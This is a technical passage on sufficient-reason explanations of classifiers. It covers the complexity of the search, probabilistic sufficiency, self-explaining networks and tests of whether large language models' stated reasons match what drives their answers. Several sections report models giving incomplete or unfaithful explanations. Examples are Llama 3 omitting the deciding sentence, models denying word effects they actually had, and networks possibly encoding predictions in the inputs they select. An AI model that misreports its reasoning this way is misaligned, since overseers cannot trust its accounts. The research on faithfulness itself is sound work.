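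### Finding an irreducible reason

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) find sufficient reasons for any classifier expressible as a set of constraints. They use the standard deletion algorithm, which tries to remove the inputs one at a time. For each input, a solver lets that input and those already deleted vary, and searches for a combination of values that changes the output.

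For (1, 1, 1), we test the inputs in order. Freeing x1 allows (0, 1, 1), which outputs 0, so we keep x1. Freeing x2 doesn't change the output, because the output equals x1 when x3 = 1, so we drop x2. Freeing x3 as well allows (1, 0, 0), which outputs 0, so we keep x3. The result is {x1, x3}. Testing x3 first would give {x1, x2}.

The algorithm needs only one pass through the inputs, because if freeing an input breaks the guarantee, freeing it later, when more inputs are free, breaks it too.

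Ignatiev and colleagues use neural networks built from rectified linear units, each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. One yes-or-no variable per unit records which case applies, and everything else is linear, so standard optimisation software can run the checks. Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025), in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, give the example of a patient whom a network diagnoses with flu. If sneezing and a headache are a sufficient reason, the network would give the same diagnosis for any weight and age. In their tests on networks with two layers and tens of neurons, a more compact set of constraints cut the total time by up to 16%. This approach cannot yet handle large networks.

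### Why a smallest reason is harder to find

The deletion algorithm can return a reason that is much longer than necessary. To find a smallest one, Ignatiev and colleagues build it up from counterexamples. For (1, 0, 1), the search could go like this:

1. Try no inputs. The solver finds (0, 0, 1), which outputs 0 and differs from the case only in x1. Every sufficient reason must therefore include x1.
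2. Try {x1}. The solver finds (1, 0, 0), which outputs 0 and differs only in x3. Every sufficient reason must therefore include x3.
3. Try {x1, x3}. The solver finds no counterexample, so this is a smallest reason.

If a counterexample differs in several inputs, the reason must include at least one of them. The algorithm always tries a smallest set that meets all the requirements so far, so the first set that works is as small as possible. But the number of counterexamples can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, while the deletion algorithm needs only one check per input.

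In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues compare these tasks for three kinds of classifier with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "hard" means that no algorithm is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

| Task | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether given values force the output | Fast | Fast | Hard |
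| Find a smallest set that forces it | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| Count the completions that give a certain output | Hard | Fast | Hard |

A completion assigns values to the inputs that the explanation leaves out. For a neural network, finding a smallest set would probably be hard even if a solver did every check instantly.

A smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear classifier, which adds up a separate contribution from each input and compares the total with a threshold. Fixing an input prevents a loss from that total, and the size of the loss doesn't depend on the other inputs. We can therefore find a smallest reason by fixing the inputs with the largest possible losses first, until the rest can no longer change the output. In a decision tree, the value of fixing one input can depend on which others are fixed, as with x3 in the switch example.

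### Ruling out impossible inputs

A guarantee that covers every combination of inputs also covers combinations that never occur. Gorji and Rubin give the example of two drugs, A and B, that doctors never prescribe together. The reason "the patient takes A and does not take B" can then be shortened to "the patient takes A".

They treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs, so a reason has to guarantee the output only for possible ones. Suppose x1 always equals x2 in the switch example. The possible rows are then (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the output equals x1 in all of them. The value of x1 is therefore sufficient by itself, whatever the switch setting.

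The same algorithms still work if we apply them to the statement "if the input is possible, the output is 1". Using "the input is possible and the output is 1" instead gives longer reasons, because the selected values must then also prove that the input is possible. In the switch example, the reason would have to include both x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.

Constraints can also create reasons that seem irrelevant, such as x2 = 1 at (1, 1, 1) when x1 always equals x2. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that the number of such reasons can grow exponentially. Suppose a classifier outputs its 21st bit, and a constraint makes that bit 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 bits are 1. If all the bits are 1, any ten of the first 20 form a sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 reasons besides the 21st bit itself.

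Their solution is to discard a reason if another one covers all the same possible cases and more. Here, that leaves only the 21st bit. This rule doesn't help when x1 and x2 are always equal, because x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 cover exactly the same cases. The extra comparison also makes the search considerably harder. Searching a sample of cases takes less computation, but the reasons found for different decisions may then be inconsistent with one another.

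### Allowing some exceptions

Even without impossible inputs, a guarantee with no exceptions can require very long explanations. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, point out that altering a small patch of an image can often change a classifier's prediction. A sufficient reason then has to cover most of the image, even if the object in it is small.

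They therefore require the output to stay the same only with probability δ. If f is the classifier and z is a random input, a set v is δ-sufficient for the case x when

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_v = x_v) ≥ δ.

In their version, the free inputs are independent fair bits. The table gives this probability for two cases in the switch example that differ only in x3.

| Values fixed | At (1, 0, 1), where the output is 1 | At (1, 0, 0), where the output is 0 |
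|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

At δ = 0.75, the smallest reason is x1 = 1 for (1, 0, 1) and x2 = 0 for (1, 0, 0). The switch, x3, determines which input is in the explanation but appears in neither explanation itself. The choice of input encodes information about the output, because the output is 1 in 75% of all cases where x1 = 1, but in every case where x1 = 1 is the explanation.

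A lower δ therefore has the same effect as a size limit that is too tight. For any δ above 0.75, the smallest reason at (1, 0, 1) is {x1, x3}, which includes the switch. For any δ above 0.5 and up to 0.75, it is {x1}. Someone who chose δ = 0.7 as a reasonable tolerance for exceptions would get no warning that this removed the switch from every explanation.

### Averages that hide disagreement

A δ-sufficient set limits how often the decision changes, while another standard is to match the classifier's average prediction. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) compares a measure of each kind. The same-decision probability is the probability used to define δ-sufficiency, but with the free inputs drawn from the data distribution. The expected prediction is the average of the classifier's output probabilities over the same draws.

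The two can disagree when hidden inputs have opposite effects. Suppose a classifier with three independent fair bits gives y = 1 the probability 0.3 + 0.4x1 + 0.2x2 − 0.2x3, and decides "yes" if this is at least 0.6. For (1, 1, 1), the probability is 0.7. With only x1 = 1 known, there are four equally likely completions:

| x2 | x3 | Probability that y = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Yes |
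| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | Yes |

The average prediction is 0.7, the same as the full prediction, so {x1} passes the probabilistic test for sufficiency. It passes only because the effects of x2 and x3 cancel out. The same-decision probability is 0.75, so {x1} is not sufficient in the strict sense.

Wang and colleagues use the expected prediction, partly because the same-decision probability is hard to compute even for very simple models and ignores how confident the classifier is. For a "yes" decision, they look for the set of at most k inputs with the highest expected prediction. This can leave out evidence against the decision. For (1, 1, 1) above, the expected prediction is 0.8 with {x1, x2} and 0.7 with all three inputs, so their method would omit x3, the only input that counts against "yes".

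*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows that averages can also make an action look clearly best when it is often wrong. A controller has two hazard sensors, whose four combined readings are equally likely. It should brake at 00, steer at 01, and continue at 10 and 11. Without the sensors, continuing has the highest average score, at 2 compared with 1 for braking and 0.5 for steering, but it is the wrong action half the time.

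### When an extra input weakens a reason

In the switch example at (1, 0, 1), the output stays the same with probability 0.75 when only x1 is fixed, but with probability 0.5 when x2 is fixed too. The probability is therefore not monotone in the set of fixed inputs.

The deletion algorithm can therefore return a set that is not irreducible. For the input (1, 0, 1) with δ = 0.75, if the algorithm tests x3 first, it keeps x3, because deleting it would leave {x1, x2}, with a probability of 0.5. It then deletes x2, keeps x1 and returns {x1, x3}, although {x1} is already enough. Here, a second pass would delete x3.

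Further passes don't always help. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, describe a tree that outputs 1 unless exactly two of its three bits are 1. For (1, 1, 1), deleting any one bit lowers the probability of outputting 1 from 1 to 0.5. This is below δ = 5/8, so the algorithm stops immediately and returns all three bits. But the tree outputs 1 for five of the eight possible inputs, so the empty set is δ-sufficient.

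Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a smallest δ-sufficient set in general, even for decision trees, for any fixed δ above zero. Finding an irreducible δ-sufficient set is also hard if δ is part of the input, although it is easy at δ = 1. The difficulty is in searching for the set, since a given set can be checked by counting completions, which is fast for trees.

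For general Boolean circuits, which simple neural networks can imitate, searching through subsets of inputs and checking whether each is sufficient are both hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-sufficient set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. The NP part reflects the search, and the PP part reflects the counting needed for each check.

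Random sampling makes the counting manageable if we accept errors on sets whose probability is very close to δ. But finding the smallest set remains hard, even approximately. Returning all d inputs gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest non-empty one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any fixed α above zero, so none can guarantee a much better result than returning every input.

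### When the search becomes easy

These results concern the worst case, and many classifiers have structure that makes the search easier. Arenas and colleagues identify two such properties for trees, one of which is that any branch shares only a few inputs with the rest of the tree. This makes both smallest and irreducible δ-sufficient sets easy to find. A tree for the switch example tests x3, then x1 on one side and x2 on the other, so its two branches share no inputs.

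The other property is that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Irreducible sets are easy to find when a classifier has this property. The switch example lacks it, since changing x3 from 0 to 1 in (0, 1, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0. Arenas and colleagues also report that general-purpose logic solvers can handle practical cases that have neither property.

In 2026, Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that the search also becomes easier if the same set of inputs must be used for every case. They show that the probability of keeping the same output, averaged over all cases, never falls when an input is added to the set. If a share p of the cases with the same values for the selected inputs have output 1, two random cases from that group have the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Splitting the group by another input can't lower the average of this probability,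 because p² + (1 − p)² is convex in p.

In the switch example, the average is 0.5 for no inputs or for x3 alone, 0.625 for x1 or x2 alone, 0.75 for any pair and 1 for all three. Adding an input never lowers the average, so the deletion algorithm works again. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that it finds an irreducible set in polynomial time for decision trees with independent inputs, and for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time if the average is over a fixed dataset. For neural networks and tree ensembles, finding an irreducible set for a single case remains hard even with a fixed dataset.

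With independent inputs, each input also contributes more as the set grows. Adding x3 does not change the average if the set is empty, but raises it by 0.125 if the set contains x1 and by 0.25 if it contains both x1 and x2. For a fixed dataset, this pattern lets a simple forward search find a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. No such guarantee is possible for single cases unless P = NP.

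The easier problem concerns the whole population, though, rather than individual inputs. At δ = 0.75, {x1, x3} is an acceptable set for the population, but when x3 = 0, the classifier copies x2, so fixing x1 and x3 leaves both labels equally likely.

Simas studies an even stricter requirement, that one set of inputs must preserve every decision exactly. Even checking whether one input can be removed is hard for a general circuit. The check is easier for a decision tree, where each leaf covers a box of input values and has one prediction. An input cannot be removed exactly when two boxes with different predictions overlap on all the remaining inputs, so an auditor only has to compare pairs of leaves.

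Simas applied this check to a tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve the prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 were necessary for all 4.3 billion combinations of block values. The two numbers differ only because of which inputs count as possible. The eleven-block set is enough for images like the held-out ones but could fail on unusual images.

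### Networks trained to give short reasons

Another way to avoid a long search is to train the classifier to produce its own reasons. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Gur and Eliav, 2025) introduces sufficient subset training (SST), in which the network outputs a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each input. Inputs that score at least 0.5 form the reason.

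Each training case goes through the network twice. The first pass uses the whole case. The second keeps the values in the reason and changes the others. The loss has three parts: the usual prediction error, a penalty if the second pass doesn't reproduce the first prediction, and a charge for the total of the input scores. The unselected values can be replaced in three ways, each for a different kind of sufficiency:

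- a fixed baseline, such as black pixels or a mask symbol for words;
- random values;
- small changes chosen by an attack that tries to change the prediction.

In the main image test, attacks could change each unselected pixel by at most 0.12. The comparison includes SIS (the backward search by Carter and colleagues), Anchors (which samples altered inputs), and a gradient-based search. Each pair of numbers below gives the average percentage of the image in the reason, then the percentage of test images for which the reason withstood the attack.

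| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Seconds per ImageNet reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.4 / 99.3 | 13.0 / 90.4 | 0.5 / 80.9 | About 0.0001 |
| SIS | 2.4 / 98.1 | 0.9 / 84.6 | 0.2 / 77.3 | 262 |
| Anchors | 9.0 / 97.5 | 20.9 / 86.5 | 20.3 / 88.9 | 119 |
| Gradient search | 40.4 / 97.6 | 60.7 / 92.4 | 79.0 / 90.9 | 267 |

SST has a large speed advantage because it produces a reason with each prediction. It does best on digits, where its reasons are the shortest and most reliable. On ImageNet, reasons from Anchors and gradient search held more often than SST's but were far longer. SST also raised the classifier's accuracy by 0.15 percentage points on digits, but lowered it by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points on ImageNet.

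When a mask symbol replaced the unselected words in film reviews, SST's reasons preserved the prediction 98% of the time and contained 29% of the words. SIS did about as well with 23% of the words. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, SST's reasons preserved the prediction 96% of the time and SIS's only 49%, though SST used 39% of the words and SIS used 13%.

These percentages are test results and don't prove sufficiency as a solver would, because a reason that withstands one attack can fail against a stronger one. The test is also much weaker than logical sufficiency, because the unselected pixels stay close to their original values. If such small changes never altered a network's prediction, even an empty reason would pass. The table also doesn't compare explanations of the same classifier, since SST explains a specially trained network and the other methods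 explained ordinary ones.

SST also trains its predictor on inputs that its own selector has chosen, as L2X and INVASE do, so the network could learn to encode its prediction in the choice of inputs. With random replacement values, its reasons for digits averaged 0.65% of the image, or about five of 784 pixels, and preserved the prediction 99.1% of the time. Five pixels are very few for identifying a handwritten digit without such encoding. Bassan, Gur and Eliav compare the reasons' size, reliability and computation time, and a network that encoded its predictions could do well on all three.

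## Explanations written by language models

People often ask a large language model to give reasons for its answer. If the reasons have to be words from the input, they are a selection like any other and can be scored the same way. In 2024, Puli and colleagues tested the words that Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 named as its reasons, and concluded that its explanations encode.

### The film-review test

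The test used 10,000 short film reviews generated from a template. The first sentence of each review applied one adjective to the writer's day and another to the film. The second sentence was either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The two adjectives correspond to x1 and x2 in the switch example, and the second sentence corresponds to x3 because it determines which adjective describes the film.

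Llama 3's task was to label each review as positive or negative about the film and select the words that explained its label. In one review, the first sentence described the day as "resplendent" and the film as "hollow", and the second sentence was "That is it". Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the second sentence swapped the adjectives, it selected "resplendent" instead. In over 70% of cases, its explanation was a marginal encoding, which included the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

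To compute STRIPE-X, the score that penalises encoding, Puli and colleagues kept the 8,136 reviews for which Llama 3 made one of its five most common selections. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller language model, for the two models that the score requires. The table compares their results with values for two ideal rules, calculated by assuming that positive and negative adjectives are equally common and that the two second sentences are equally common.

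| Explanation | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X with α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right adjective and the second sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The right adjective only | −0.288 | 0.216 | −4.60 |
| Llama 3's selections, as measured | −0.497 | 0.114 | −2.78 |

Llama 3's score is far below −0.69, the lowest score a non-encoding explanation can get if the estimates are right. Unlike the image test's result, this one hardly depends on α, since any α above about 1.7 would have put the score below −0.69. The measured meter value is about half the value for the pure marginal rule. Llama 3 didn't always follow that rule, and the GPT-2 models may also have missed some of the encoding.

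### A prompt with two demands

The prompt asked Llama 3 to select "as few words as possible" and to include "all the words that you looked at". A complete answer needs the adjective and at least part of the second sentence, but the request for brevity is a reason to leave that sentence out. The prompt therefore asked for a reductive explanation, though it set no fixed limit on length. In the switch example, even an ideal method encodes when it may show only one input, so the result may be due as much to the request for brevity as to Llama 3. Repeating the test without that request would have helped to separate the two effects, but Puli and colleagues report only one prompt.

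The prompt also gave two worked examples in which the second sentence settled which adjective described the film, and it told Llama 3 to switch the adjectives if that sentence said to. Llama 3 could have treated the sentence as part of the instructions rather than as a reason for its answer. A person given the same prompt might well have answered "hollow" too.

The reviews are artificial, and real reviewers hardly ever reverse their adjectives. Changing the second sentence changed which adjective Llama 3 named, so that sentence did affect the output. But the experiment scores the words Llama 3 named and doesn't observe the model's computation, so it can't show whether the same process produced both those words and the model's answer.

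Llama 3 is now an old model, and nobody appears to have repeated the encoding test on a current one. Related studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether the inputs that models name are the ones that change their answers.

### Do the named words change the answer?

The simplest check is to remove the named words and ask the model again in a separate session. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used this kind of self-consistency check and found that the results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

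Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, applied the check to Tulu-2, an older model family built on Llama 2. Each model judged the sentiment of short texts and named the most important word in each. Redacting that word changed the answer in only 12% of cases for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one.

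Those rates are low partly because most texts probably contain no single word that would pass. Doi and colleagues also found the most influential word directly, by redacting each word in turn. In a sample of 1,000 texts, redacting that word changed the smaller model's answer only 34% of the time and the larger model's 30%. Training the models to name the most influential word raised their rates to 30% and 26%, close to the most that one-word explanations could achieve.

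This check only tests whether the named words matter, so it can't detect when an explanation omits the switch, the input that made those words matter. An explanation that names only "hollow" could easily pass, because redacting "hollow" leaves "resplendent" as the only adjective.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked newer models to explain each answer in two ways. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B decided whether two records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing. The models scored how much each word or field had contributed to the answer, and also rewrote the records so that their answer would change. Across the models and prompts, at most 5% of the words they changed were among those they had scored highest. For whole fields, the overlap ranged from 1% to 45%.

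Low overlap doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because there can be many ways to flip an answer. But the scores were also unstable. When Claude or Llama ranked the fields under different prompts, the model's rankings often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6. Methods that alter the records and rerun the model gave more reliable explanations, but they need many more calls to the model.

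### Important inputs that models leave out

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, come closer to addressing the problem of omitted inputs. They tested five Claude, GPT and Gemini models, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort, on two tasks with 100 synthetic cases each. In one task, the model used 18 facts about a client to choose one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the riskiness of prompts that each contained three or four of eight kinds of risk. In both, the model also had to name the three factors that had influenced it most.

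The researchers then measured the influence of each factor in two ways, with three trials for each. A factor's necessity score is how often the answer changed when they altered or removed only that factor. Its sufficiency score is how often the answer stayed the same when they kept that factor and hid the others. They counted how often at least one factor the model had not named scored higher than the lowest-scoring one it had named.

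| Task | By necessity | By sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Matching advisors | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Rating risk | 25.8% | 8.9% |

This test is demanding, especially for advisors, because it compares the worst of three named factors with the best of 15 unnamed ones. If no two factors tied, three factors picked at random would fail it in 815 of 816 cases. Ties are common with only three trials, but the models' choices clearly contain some information. The three named factors had an average necessity score of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed ones. The lower rates for risk are partly due to the small number of alternatives. If a prompt has four risks and the model names three, only one is left unnamed.

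As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of cases in which it left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% to 40% for the advisor and from 25% to 3% for risk ratings. The order in which it ranked its three factors did not improve as steadily.

Pawar and colleagues score factors one at a time, so their method can miss a switch. In the noiseless version of the switch example, changing x3 at (1, 0, 1) flips the output, so the necessity test would show that x3 matters. At (1, 1, 1), changing x3 has no effect, so an explanation that named only x1 would pass the test, although x1 alone doesn't guarantee the output. The sufficiency test would miss x3 in both cases, because x3 predicts nothing by itself. A more direct test of a reductive explanation would keep all three named factors together and hide the other 15.

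The prompt also required explanations to name exactly three factors, so a model whose choice of advisor depended on five had to leave two out. Some of the omissions may therefore be due to this limit.

### Words that matter but explain nothing

A complete list of the words that affect a language model's output might not make a good explanation. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted earlier words, one at a time, from the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. In one case, deleting "and" changed the most likely next word from "complete" to "significant". When asked, the model predicted that the deletion would change nothing.

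They repeated this for many words that did change the next word. Two Qwen 3.5 models wrongly denied the effect in 31% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions, and two Gemma 3 models did so in 11% to 46%. But changing the next word may not change the answer. Human annotators reviewed 150 of the words whose effect one of the Qwen models had denied, and judged 87% of them unnecessary to the reasoning.

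Some of these words seem to lower the model's accuracy. In each question, Jiang and colleagues found the most influential of the words the model had called irrelevant, suppressed it, and had the model answer again. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 72.3% to 81.2%. Averaged across five benchmarks, the four models' gains were smaller, from 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

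A short explanation is hard to give here because a list of every word that affects the output would be full of words like "and", while a list of only the words relevant to the question would leave out real influences. Llama 3 was told to include everything it had looked at, but not which kind of list to produce.

### Whether a model can report what it used

That instruction also assumes that a model can identify which inputs it used. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, then making the edit and comparing the result with their replies. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters called "max" and "min".

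Training on such experiments made two Qwen models much better at predicting the effects of edits, and about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues also trained each of two small models on data about itself and about the other. The other model's predictions were as accurate as the model's own in both cases, so they found no evidence that a model has privileged access to the causes of its own behaviour.

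An explanation can be useful without such access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers to related questions. Accuracy rose for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These results are more favourable than those of the word-by-word tests, but they measure how much an explanation helps, and it can help even if it omits a switch.

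### Why free text needs another definition

Most explanations from language models are new sentences rather than lists of words from the input. They can state intermediate conclusions that no subset of the review contains, such as "the film was hollow, because the writer reversed the adjectives". The definition of encoding compares the selected values with the choice of which inputs to select, so it does not apply to explanations that select no inputs.

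One way to avoid this problem is to test a single factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a factor into the prompt and counts the explanation as faithful if it mentions the factor exactly when the insertion changes the answer. In the film reviews, an explanation would have to mention the reversal if one adjective was positive and the other negative, but not if both were positive. The test works however the explanation is worded, but it covers only factors that someone has thought to insert.

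*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) instead extends the definition of sufficiency to free-text explanations. Whether a subset is sufficient depends on the model's answers to other inputs that share the selected values. A free-text explanation is sufficient if the model gives the same answer to the original input and to the other inputs that could have received that explanation.

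This changes what counts as sufficient. Under the marginal rule in the switch example, y = 1 has the same probability for every input that receives the explanation x1 = 1, so the explanation passes the new test even though {x1} is not a sufficient set. A sentence that only stated the label, such as "this review is negative", would also pass. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out encoding, and Puli and colleagues had left the extension of their encoding detectors to free text for future work.

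Whether an explanation is sufficient also depends on which inputs are possible. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's output can vary among inputs with the same explanation, that explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. For example, "The review calls something hollow" is sufficient if reviewers only use that word to describe films, but not if they also use it to describe their day.

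In SCSuff, a test by Nguyen and colleagues, a language model answers a question and explains its answer. The model then supplies the distribution for the test by writing alternative inputs that fit the explanation. It answers those too, and the researchers compare these answers with the original. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as a favourable setting because the model chooses the alternatives, but they still found the explanations generally insufficient. Larger and more accurate models did little better.
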